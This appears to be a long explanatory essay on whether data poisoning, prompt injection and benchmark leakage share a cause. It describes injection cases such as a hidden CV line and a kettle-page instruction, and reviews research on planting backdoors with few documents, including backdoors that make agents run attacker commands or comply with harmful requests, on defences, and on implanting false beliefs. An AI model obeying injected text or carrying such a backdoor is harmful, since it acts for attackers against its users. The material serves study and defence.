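# Do training poisoning, prompt injection and test-set leakage share one cause?

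## The claim, and the three ways text reaches a language model

Data poisoning, prompt injection and test-set leakage are three ways text causes trouble for language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone poisons a model by placing text in its training set to change how the model behaves. Prompt injection happens when a model obeys text from a source that has no authority over it, such as a web page. Test-set leakage, which many researchers call contamination, happens when a model gets information about a test's answers other than by using the ability the test is meant to measure, so its score may overstate that ability. Writers on computer security have traced the first two to a single cause, that a language model has no reliable way to treat a piece of text as data it should only read. If they are right, leakage might have the same cause, and one defence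 might work against all three.

### Tokens, training, context and role tags

A language model works on tokens, which OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior, the *Model Spec* (2025), define as atomic units of data "such as a word or piece of a word". The model uses the tokens it has so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Hugging Face's programmers' guide, *Chat templates*, stresses that chat models also only continue a sequence of tokens.

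Which token a model produces depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, developers run the model over a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues any text with more of the same kind. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen collection. To make an assistant, developers fine-tune the base model on text laid out as conversations. Changes to the parameters last, so any effect a training document had on the model carries into every later conversation.

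The context is all the text a model gets for one run: the developer's instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far, and anything returned by tools, which are programs the assistant can call, for example to fetch web pages. Reading the context doesn't change the model's parameters, so the text affects only that run unless the product saves part of it in a memory for later runs.

Because all of this arrives as one sequence, developers use role tags to show who wrote what. A role tag is a marker in the model's input that shows whether the text after it comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. These markers are tokens too, and a model learns what they mean from examples during fine-tuning. Hugging Face gives an example of two chat models built from the same base model that use different markers. Either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. If a programmer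 leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Tags also indicate how much authority a text has. In OpenAI's ordering, an instruction in a system message outranks one from the developer who built the product, and the developer's outranks the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority of their own. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tool tag as marking outside content that a model should use as information but never obey. This is what developers want, but OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the specification, and Ye and colleagues found that models tend to treat text according to how it sounds, regardless of its tag. The specification also blurs the roles somewhat, since OpenAI defines the user role as input from end users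 "or a catch-all for data" that someone wants the model to have.

### Three failures

Anyone who can put text where a developer will collect it can try to poison a model. People worry most about backdoors, which are learned behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger, such as a rare phrase. A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so it can pass the standard tests, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*.

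Prompt injection happens after training, while the model is in use. It is indirect when the hostile text arrives in retrieved content, so the attacker doesn't need access to the system. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter whose software asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The harm depends on what the model has permission to do. A chatbot that can only print text can do little more than give a bad answer, while an agent with access to a mailbox can forward the mail. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

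Test-set leakage can happen without an attacker. Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are on the public web, where the programs that gather training text collect them. A model can then reproduce an answer from its training text without working it out. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that a model may memorise public test sets and so look more robust than it is. In such a case, people draw the wrong conclusion from the score, though there may be nothing wrong with the model itself.

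### One page, three routes

A page on a fictional kettle shop's website has a quiz question, "At roughly what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?", with the answer, about 70 °C, underneath. Lower down, in small type, is an instruction for AI assistants to recommend the Larkfield kettle, which is also fictional. The page is harmless.

Suppose a developer's crawler collects the page for training. The training procedure then adjusts the model to predict each token on it, including the boiling point and the kettle line. Nobody has asked the model for a recommendation at this stage, and the line is just a string of words to predict, however it is phrased. One copy among billions of pages will probably have no noticeable effect, but if the shop filled the web with such pages in the hope that future models would favour Larkfield, that would be data poisoning.

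The page can also reach the model through a tool. A user asks an assistant to compare kettles, and the assistant fetches the page into its context. The user wants it to take the prices and wattage from the page. If it follows an instruction in the small type to recommend the Larkfield, that is an indirect prompt injection.

The last route involves the quiz. An examiner testing whether models can reason about air pressure happens to use the Everest question. A model that was trained on the page may answer "about 70 °C" from memory, and a model that finds the page with a search tool during the test may copy the answer. Either gets the mark, but the examiner doesn't learn whether it can reason about air pressure. The kettle line isn't involved here, and the answer on the page is true.

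Lines like the one in small type do exist. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive that also supplies text for training, and added records from two services that scan internet servers. They confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems, of which 1,040, on 1,006 pages, promoted some content or product. Such instructions seldom work. In 5,200 trials with 13 models and various kinds of injection, compliance reached at most 8 per cent, when smaller models read a page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the models received the page with its structure intact. Google searched Common Crawl for similar instructions and also found businesses trying to get assistants to promote them over others.

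Microsoft (2026) found a variant that is harder to handle with role tags. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 real businesses that tried to make AI assistants remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it. The trick relied mainly on a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the assistant with a request already filled in that included the company's sentence. The assistant therefore received the company's words as part of the user's message. The role tag correctly recorded the channel but not the text's provenance, meaning where it came from and who controlled it. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several of the behaviours reported earlier.

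### Telephones, memory and databases

The American telephone network of the 1960s had the same kind of problem, as the security writer Bruce Schneier describes in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a May 2024 essay on his blog, Schneier on Security. AT&T's switches took their commands as tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. Playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone got the caller a free call, and a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complex or try to keep them secret, but none of that fixed the problem, because callers could still send commands by sound. The fix was Signaling System 7, a redesign that became a standard in the 1980s and sent commands over a separate channel, so callers' sounds could no longer control the switches.

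Ordinary computers have a version of the same weakness, since they keep programs and data in one memory and nothing in a byte marks it as one or the other. In a buffer overflow attack, someone sends a program more data than it set aside room for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, and the machine can then run it. Some defences are built into hardware. Processors can block execution of memory regions that hold data, and David C mentions ARM's Memory Tagging Extension, which tags memory and has the chip check the tags.

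The most common comparison is with SQL injection. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. A careless program builds a command by pasting a visitor's words into SQL text, such as "find the customer named" followed by whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's words separately, as the placeholder's value. The database has already settled what the command is by then, so it searches for a customer whose name is that fragment and finds none.

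### Schneier's claim and the NCSC's reply

Schneier puts prompt injection in this family and counts malicious instructions in a model's training data as a form of it. He identifies the underlying fault as "the commingling of data and commands", whether the data is training text, a prompt or some other input. Developers can block a particular attack once they know of it, but not the whole class, because the attacks are endless. Schneier says the comparison with the telephone fails here, because AT&T could split its channel without losing anything, whereas people want a language model's behaviour to change in response to new training data and instructions. He calls the data's effect on the code "a feature, not a bug".

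The argument is strong, but it depends heavily on the word "data". Training text permanently changes the model's parameters, while a prompt changes what the model computes in one run. Schneier describes both as the model modifying itself in response to its input. That description may identify something the two have in common, or it may only apply the same phrase to two different mechanisms.

Schneier has since restated the case with Barath Raghavan as co-author. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025) describes an attack that combines the two routes. An attacker plants coded instructions in web text, waits for a developer to train on it, and later triggers the behaviour through ordinary input. Schneier and Raghavan write that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". Role tags are an attempt at such a mechanism, but Schneier and Raghavan argue that attackers can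 copy the delimiters and claim priority for themselves. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026) is less consistent. It calls prompt injection unsolvable in one passage, but in another it takes a position that is easier to defend, that nobody knows whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through the same channel could be immune, or how much of the weakness is inherent and how much comes from the way developers train.

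None of these essays discusses test-set leakage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang come closest to explaining all three failures together. Their survey covers each of them and names a root cause, that natural language serves as data, instruction, policy, evidence and plan at once. But they offer this as the root cause of attacks on prompts. They mention leaked benchmarks elsewhere, alongside data poisoning, as something developers should monitor. The idea that all three failures share one cause is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

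David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) whose CV example appeared earlier, warned security staff in December 2025 against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. A database engine already treats commands and values differently, so a parameterised query only has to make sure the visitor's words are handled as values. A language model makes no such distinction, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over anything in the data, highlight the data, or try to detect attacks, but David C thinks each of these methods imposes a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does.

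David C prefers to compare the language model to a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls the language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that it will be fooled and to limit what it can do when that happens. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong tool. Gavish (2026), who works for a company that sells such systems, similarly says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection can't be solved once and then left alone.

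Schneier and David C largely agree on the mechanics. Both think that the model lacks a boundary, and neither knows how to supply one. The NCSC worries that developers who hear the word "injection" will wait for an equivalent of the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection but only when programmers use it. If anything, David C is too optimistic about SQL. He writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, but MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues software flaws, ranks it second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before.

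The argument from "next token" also has a gap, since the lack of a built-in boundary does not by itself show that nobody can build one. At the lowest level, a computer's memory doesn't distinguish between program and data either, and engineers added that distinction. A better argument against role tags is that nothing forces a model to obey them. A processor has to stop when it reaches memory it may not execute, while a model weighs a role tag along with all the other tokens.

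### Three senses of "inert"

A boundary would make text inert, meaning that reading it would change what a system does only in the ways intended. The definition allows intended changes because a fetched page that had no effect on the answer would be useless. Schneier's remark about features and bugs applies to fetched pages as much as to training. But "inert" can mean three things, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for another.

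Text is *not obeyed* when a model does not carry out the instructions in it. This is the sense that matters for prompt injection, and the tool tag should ensure that the text it marks is not obeyed.

Text is *not believed* when a model does not treat its claims as true in what it writes next. An assistant could believe a page without obeying it. For example, it could ignore the order to recommend the Larkfield but still tell the user that the Larkfield is the best kettle on the market, because another sentence on the page said so. The prompts that Microsoft collected combine an order with a claim, since they instruct the assistant to remember who deserves trust.

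Text is *not learned from* when training on it doesn't change the model's later behaviour. A model can learn from the kettle line without obeying or believing it, for example by getting better at writing small type for kettle shops. Data poisoning depends on the model learning from text in some way, as does leakage when the answers arrive through training. The Everest answer shows how much learning can differ from obeying and believing. It contains no instruction to obey, and nobody wants the model to disbelieve it, because it is true. A developer would otherwise be glad for the model to learn it, and it does harm only because an examiner later asks that very question.

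The same words can also call for different treatment in different places. When Google searched the web for known injection phrases, most of the results were research papers and security articles that quoted the phrases to explain them. A model that reads such an article should believe that people use the quoted command but should not obey it, and a developer may well want to train the model on the whole article.

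Some site owners now ask in writing for the third kind of inertness, that no model learn from their pages. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,051 lines that assert copyright restrictions, including "Do not train on this content". Such an instruction can work only if someone or something obeys it, and nothing in an ordinary training run does. Unless the developer has written a filter for those six words, training fits the model to them along with the rest of the page.

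## How poisoned training text plants a backdoor

The line "Do not train on this content" has no effect on an ordinary training run because of the arithmetic of a single training step. The same arithmetic lets an attacker plant a backdoor using documents that contain no commands.

### One training step

Take the kettle shop's page again. The training program splits it into tokens, x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. At each position it takes the model's probability for the token that is actually on the page and computes the negative logarithm. The average over the page is the prediction loss:

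L(θ) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, and p is the probability the model computes with them. A token with a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6, so text the model predicts badly has a high loss.

The program then computes the gradient, ∇L(θ), which is a list with one number for each parameter. Each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. To lower the loss, the program moves the parameters the other way:

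θ(new) = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate, η, is a small number that the developer chooses. In practice, the program averages the loss over a batch of documents before each update, and most developers use a method that also rescales the gradient, but this adds no new information about the text.

The update therefore depends on the tokens, the current parameters and the learning rate. The formula has no term for who wrote the page, whether it is true, or whether anyone meant it as an example to follow. The order to recommend the Larkfield goes in as a dozen or so tokens, and the update makes those tokens more probable after the ones that precede them. If the page names its author, the name goes in as tokens too. A developer can act on provenance before the step runs by dropping the page, giving it less weight or leaving some of its tokens out of the loss (loss masking), but has to make that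 decision outside the formula.

### From repeated pairs to a conditional behaviour

One training step on one document changes a model very little, so an attacker plants a backdoor by supplying many documents that pair the same trigger with the same response. Suppose a few hundred documents each contain an odd word followed by gibberish. Each time the model trains on one of them, the update raises the probability of gibberish after that word. Training on millions of ordinary documents raises the probability of sensible text everywhere else.

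The model can have a low loss on both kinds of document because it computes each probability from the preceding tokens. Training adjusts its parameters so that the odd word switches the output from sense to gibberish, because this lowers the loss. The finished model writes normally until the odd word appears, so its ordinary test scores hardly change.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe the simplest kind of poisoning as adding a trigger to some training examples and changing their labels, which are the answers the model should learn. They trace it to image recognition, where researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in training pictures and changed the pictures' labels so that a network would misread signs with stickers. Subtler attacks leave the labels correct. When a language model is pre-trained,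 the label for each token is the next token in the document, so whoever writes the document also writes the labels.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to measure an attacker's power as a percentage of the training data. That made large models look fairly safe, since even 0.1 per cent of a huge collection is a lot of text to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents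 into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them from the attack.

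The "near-constant" claim rests on runs with three quantities of poison, which show only that the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents. Other experiments also support the claim, however. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Across the same range of dataset sizes, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German switch from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, with a success rate above 80 per cent.

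This is probably because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them barely weakens the link between trigger and response. The backdoor then depends on the number and size of the updates that strengthen the link. Souly and colleagues found that packing many poisoned examples into one batch was less efficient than spreading them out, and they suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison. When they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90.

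These are simple behaviours, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small compared with a leading commercial model. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned text. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the full process that turns a base model into an assistant.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point to public discussion pages, where anybody can add text to somebody else's website, as a route that works at the scale of the web. They also built a method for estimating how much of this text remains after developers crawl and clean the data.

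### Poison usually contains no instruction

The documents in the gibberish experiment contained gibberish after the trigger but no instructions to write it, and the model learned the pattern. Most poison works this way, by supplying examples that the model learns to reproduce as training minimizes the loss. Schneier's account of malicious instructions in training data therefore covers only a small part of the problem. A filter that looked for commands addressed to AI systems would miss poison made up only of examples.

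A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary task rather than an odd word. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 poisoned ones, in which the answer to a creative-writing task mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or name. In the main experiment, where the task was to write a poem from a title, the chosen item appeared in an average of 39 per cent of poems across all variants of the attack, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70 per cent in at least one variant. On other tasks, the item appeared in under half a per cent of answers on average. Scores on three standard benchmarks moved by only about one percentage point, so a developer running those benchmarks would see nothing wrong.

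Poison can also plant a backdoor without showing examples of the behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes a command-line agent run a command of the attacker's choosing when it meets a trigger. The experiment compared two kinds of poison at 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data. The first was sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, and the second was ordinary prose, similar to technical documentation, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. After clean training had turned the largest model, of 4 billion parameters, into an agent, the stated facts gave a success rate of 92.7 per cent and the sample conversations 3.2 per cent. Both figures are for a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, and they count an attack as successful if any of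 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. When the trigger was instead a rare string planted in the agent's input, the stated facts gave a success rate of only 10.5 per cent.

Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations easily overwrites a habit of responding a certain way, but doesn't correct a false belief. If so, a model can pick up a backdoor by believing a text as well as by imitating one. The model isn't obeying the text in either case, because nobody has asked it to do anything during training.

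Studies disagree on whether larger models are more at risk. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and also found larger models more susceptible. Sun and colleagues found no consistent link between size and susceptibility in models of 2 to 32 billion parameters.

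### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can strengthen poison instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the poison had little or no effect until they added clean data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean data made no difference to the poison's effect.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no words, German or otherwise. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through unrelated data, which researchers call subliminal learning. Here, the new model never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had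 written for other users, the new model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training doesn't explain the change, because the same number of steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still produced no German.

Adding clean training data has also strengthened backdoors outside subliminal learning. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an obsolete one made it write like someone from the 19th century in 8.1 per cent of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got bird names still in use raised the figure to 71.9 per cent. In a small image classifier, adding clean pictures to the training data raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

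Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model, a formula that splits the credit for an outcome between possible causes. In the poisoned data, the number-list task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing in the data settles which of them goes with German. Training tends to favour the smaller change to the model, and the task is a much larger part of each example than one name, so the German becomes attached to the task. Ordinary chat questions don't involve number lists, and the German never shows. Clean lists break this attachment, because they contain the task without the trait, and the name is left as the better predictor. The share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is then

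S = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where P is the number of poisoned examples, N the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger, with a much the smaller. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, S is about 0.03 when there is no clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is zero and S stays at 0.03 however much of it there is. The experiment agreed: general instruction data in place of the clean number lists gave no German at all.

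The formula is only a sketch and can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Clarke and colleagues also worked only with small models and fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pre-training. Regardless of these details, the gradient for one document depends on the current parameters, which every other document has helped to set. A poisoned document that has no effect in one training set can therefore plant a backdoor in another, and a developer who tests it alone may wrongly pass it as safe.

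### Filtering and rewriting the data

The most direct defence is to find and remove the poison before training, which can work when the poison looks odd. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on a conventional backdoor dataset whose trigger was a strange made-up word. One filter used word frequencies and the other used a language model as a judge. Both caught every poisoned example.

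They then showed that the same filters do little against poison without such a mark. A language model with a hidden preference for some person, country or religion wrote short answers to ordinary questions, and the team deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the preferred subject. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. Models from other families still acquired the preference when fine-tuned on it. None of the main filters flagged more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack and its target.

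Draganov and colleagues count 11 data-level defences that the attack survived, though one of these is a control that deletes a random tenth of the data. The strongest filter was a classifier trained on actual samples of the poison, which no real defender would have, and it stopped the attack for one of four targets. Having another model paraphrase every answer had mixed results. When the target was Ronald Reagan, GPT-4.1 named him as its favourite in 80 per cent of answers under the control and 60 per cent after paraphrasing. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the figure from 78 to 24 per cent, much more than the "marginal" reduction Draganov and colleagues describe, but the figure rose when the target was the United Kingdom.

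The main datasets in these experiments were entirely poisoned, which gave the attacker a large advantage. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, success depended on the poisoned share, with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 working as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This contradicts Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant. A likely reason is that the attack in this comparison had no trigger, so clean answers to similar questions directly counteracted the poisoned ones. The attack therefore mainly threatens developers who take much of their fine-tuning data from one source, and knowing the source may be more useful to them than reading the text.

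Rewriting does better against ordinary backdoors. In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026), a language model rewrote each training example after being shown similar harmless examples. Across five backdoor attacks and four models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6 to 30.7 per cent. Two earlier rewriting methods, which don't use harmless examples, lowered it to 41 and 43 per cent. The best defence that leaves the training data unchanged screens each token as the finished model writes. It lowered the rate to 49 per cent but took much more running time, and the other defences of this kind stayed above 67 per cent. Rewriting probably works because it destroys the exact wording that such backdoors need, which would also explain why it is less dependable against a preference spread thinly over thousands of answers. An attack success rate of 30.7 per cent is still far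 too high for a developer to rely on rewriting alone.

Screening can also fail against an attacker who has time to practise. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* with harmful training data that passed a safety monitor. Even a filter that removed 90 per cent of 2,500 poisoned documents would still leave 250, which Souly and colleagues found was enough to plant a backdoor.

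### Inspecting the trained model

A developer who can't find the poison might look for its effects. Ordinary benchmarks won't show them, but asking the model directly sometimes works. When Draganov and colleagues put questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" to models whose pro-Reagan preference needed no trigger, a judge model found something wrong every time, though it also did so in 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. An automated auditing tool called Petri hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

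Another way to detect a backdoor is to examine the model's internal activity. Early research suggested that a simple classifier trained on that activity could work, but Halloran and Bhatt report that later work found this method brittle and heavily dependent on how much of the data was poisoned.

### Training on clean data afterwards

More training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean pre-training slowly weakened the German switch. They then targeted it more directly by fine-tuning the models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the full fine-tuning brought it almost to zero in Pythia. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and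 worse answers, deactivated a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests.

Hu and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, survived three stages of clean training. With the naturally occurring trigger, its success rate in the largest model was 92.0 per cent after the first stage, 91.3 after the second and 92.7 after the third. The rate had been low before the first stage because the base model hadn't yet learned the format of the conversations, so the clean training made the backdoor usable. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors mostly did not survive such training, although Hu and colleagues cite them as having shown that backdoors do.

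The results may be compatible. In the two successful cases, the clean training worked directly against the planted behaviour by rewarding English answers or refusals. Nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data concerned the planted command, so training on it produced little gradient to weaken that command. If that is the explanation, clean training works well only if developers can guess what the attacker planted. Even a good guess may not be enough for larger models. Souly and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, in which backdoors planted during fine-tuning survived safety training, particularly in the larger models.

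## Can a label stop a model learning from a text?

Developers can leave documents they distrust out of the training set, but a model trained on no hoaxes may be poor at recognising one, and a model trained on no articles about prompt injection will learn little about it. It would be more useful to keep such documents and mark them as text whose content the model should learn about but not adopt. Developers could write the mark into the document, teach the model a tag with that meaning, or change how the training program handles the marked tokens.

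### Teaching a model something false

Safety researchers sometimes give a model a false belief on purpose, for example to test whether auditors can find it. One method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models take on such claims. For each claim, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents, averaging about 500 tokens, set in a world where the claim was true. These included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time.

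The 24 claims varied in plausibility. Some were blatantly false and contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. Subtler ones were technical, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest concerned events before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. One was that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries, which nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted.

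A model can repeat a claim without relying on it, so Slocum and colleagues went beyond direct questions. One model had learned the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. They also challenged the beliefs by telling a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to criticise a text containing the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity.

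The models consistently used all but the blatantly false claims, and mostly kept to them under pressure. Some argued back, citing details from the invented documents. When Slocum and colleagues put a claim in the system prompt instead of training the model on it, the model also used the claim but often dropped it when challenged. Extra reasoning made little difference. Another model, Qwen3-32B, switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. The blatantly false claims were less stable. The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but could point out the error when asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. The judge, another language model, skipped answers that favoured neither side, so the scores exclude them.

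The probes gave similar results. Ordinary probes classed most implanted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe on a smaller model, to detect any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. This probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, far more than the 250 that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The two set-ups differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that most of these claims had to compete with what the model had already learned, while a trigger that occurs nowhere else has no such competition.

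### A warning at the top of the page

Slocum and colleagues then added a disclaimer to the top of every training document. The short version stated that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and identified which parts were untrue. Both weakened the models' belief in the blatantly false claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous line, announcing a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Adding the disclaimer to training conversations, at the start of either the user's or the assistant's message, also affected only the blatant claims.

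When asked whether documents with the disclaimer were trustworthy, the model easily found the warning and recognised the documents as false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model either doesn't use this ability during training, or recognises the falsehood and adopts the claim anyway.

The training step suggests a reason for this. The training program processes the warning as more tokens ahead of the claim. The document still gives 450°F as the right temperature, and the update still makes those words more probable. The model could in principle learn to produce them only after a warning, but few if any of the training documents give the correct temperature without one, so almost nothing in the data favours this narrower lesson.

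Other signs of unreliability also had little effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, fictional ones or none, and found no clear difference. They also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning before using the method on it, but the model was no less susceptible.

One instruction did stop a model from believing false claims. Slocum and colleagues generated conversations instead of documents, and in each system prompt they included the false story, stated that it was false, and told the assistant to pretend it was true. After training on these conversations, the model did not believe the claims when the system prompt was removed. The same instruction worked less well at the top of a document. It removed belief in the blatant claims, but for the others it substantially lowered the score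 on only one test, in which the model compares the true and false stories.

Slocum and colleagues think that training changes how the model answers in the role and leaves its ordinary answers alone. It may also matter that an assistant trained to follow system prompts is already likely to give false answers when told to pretend, so training has little left to change. A disclaimer raises the likelihood of false answers much less.

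### Tags that acquire a meaning in training

A warning in English relies on what the model already knows about warnings. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) instead used tags that meant nothing at first. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about famous people under made-up names. Other training examples defined the names, for instance by stating that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, a "reliable" tag if the definition agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data and an "unreliable" tag if it didn't.

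In a second round of training, the model saw definitions of new names but no questions about them. All the definitions were correct, so only the tags differed. The model later answered questions about a name better if its definition had carried the reliable tag. The first round had therefore changed how much the model learned from text in the second.

The training formula has no term for a text's source, but the gradient depends on the parameters, which the first round of training had changed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared gradients and found that a definition with the reliable tag moved the parameters in a direction closer to that of questions about the same name. Learning the definition therefore improved the answers more. They consider this only part of the explanation.

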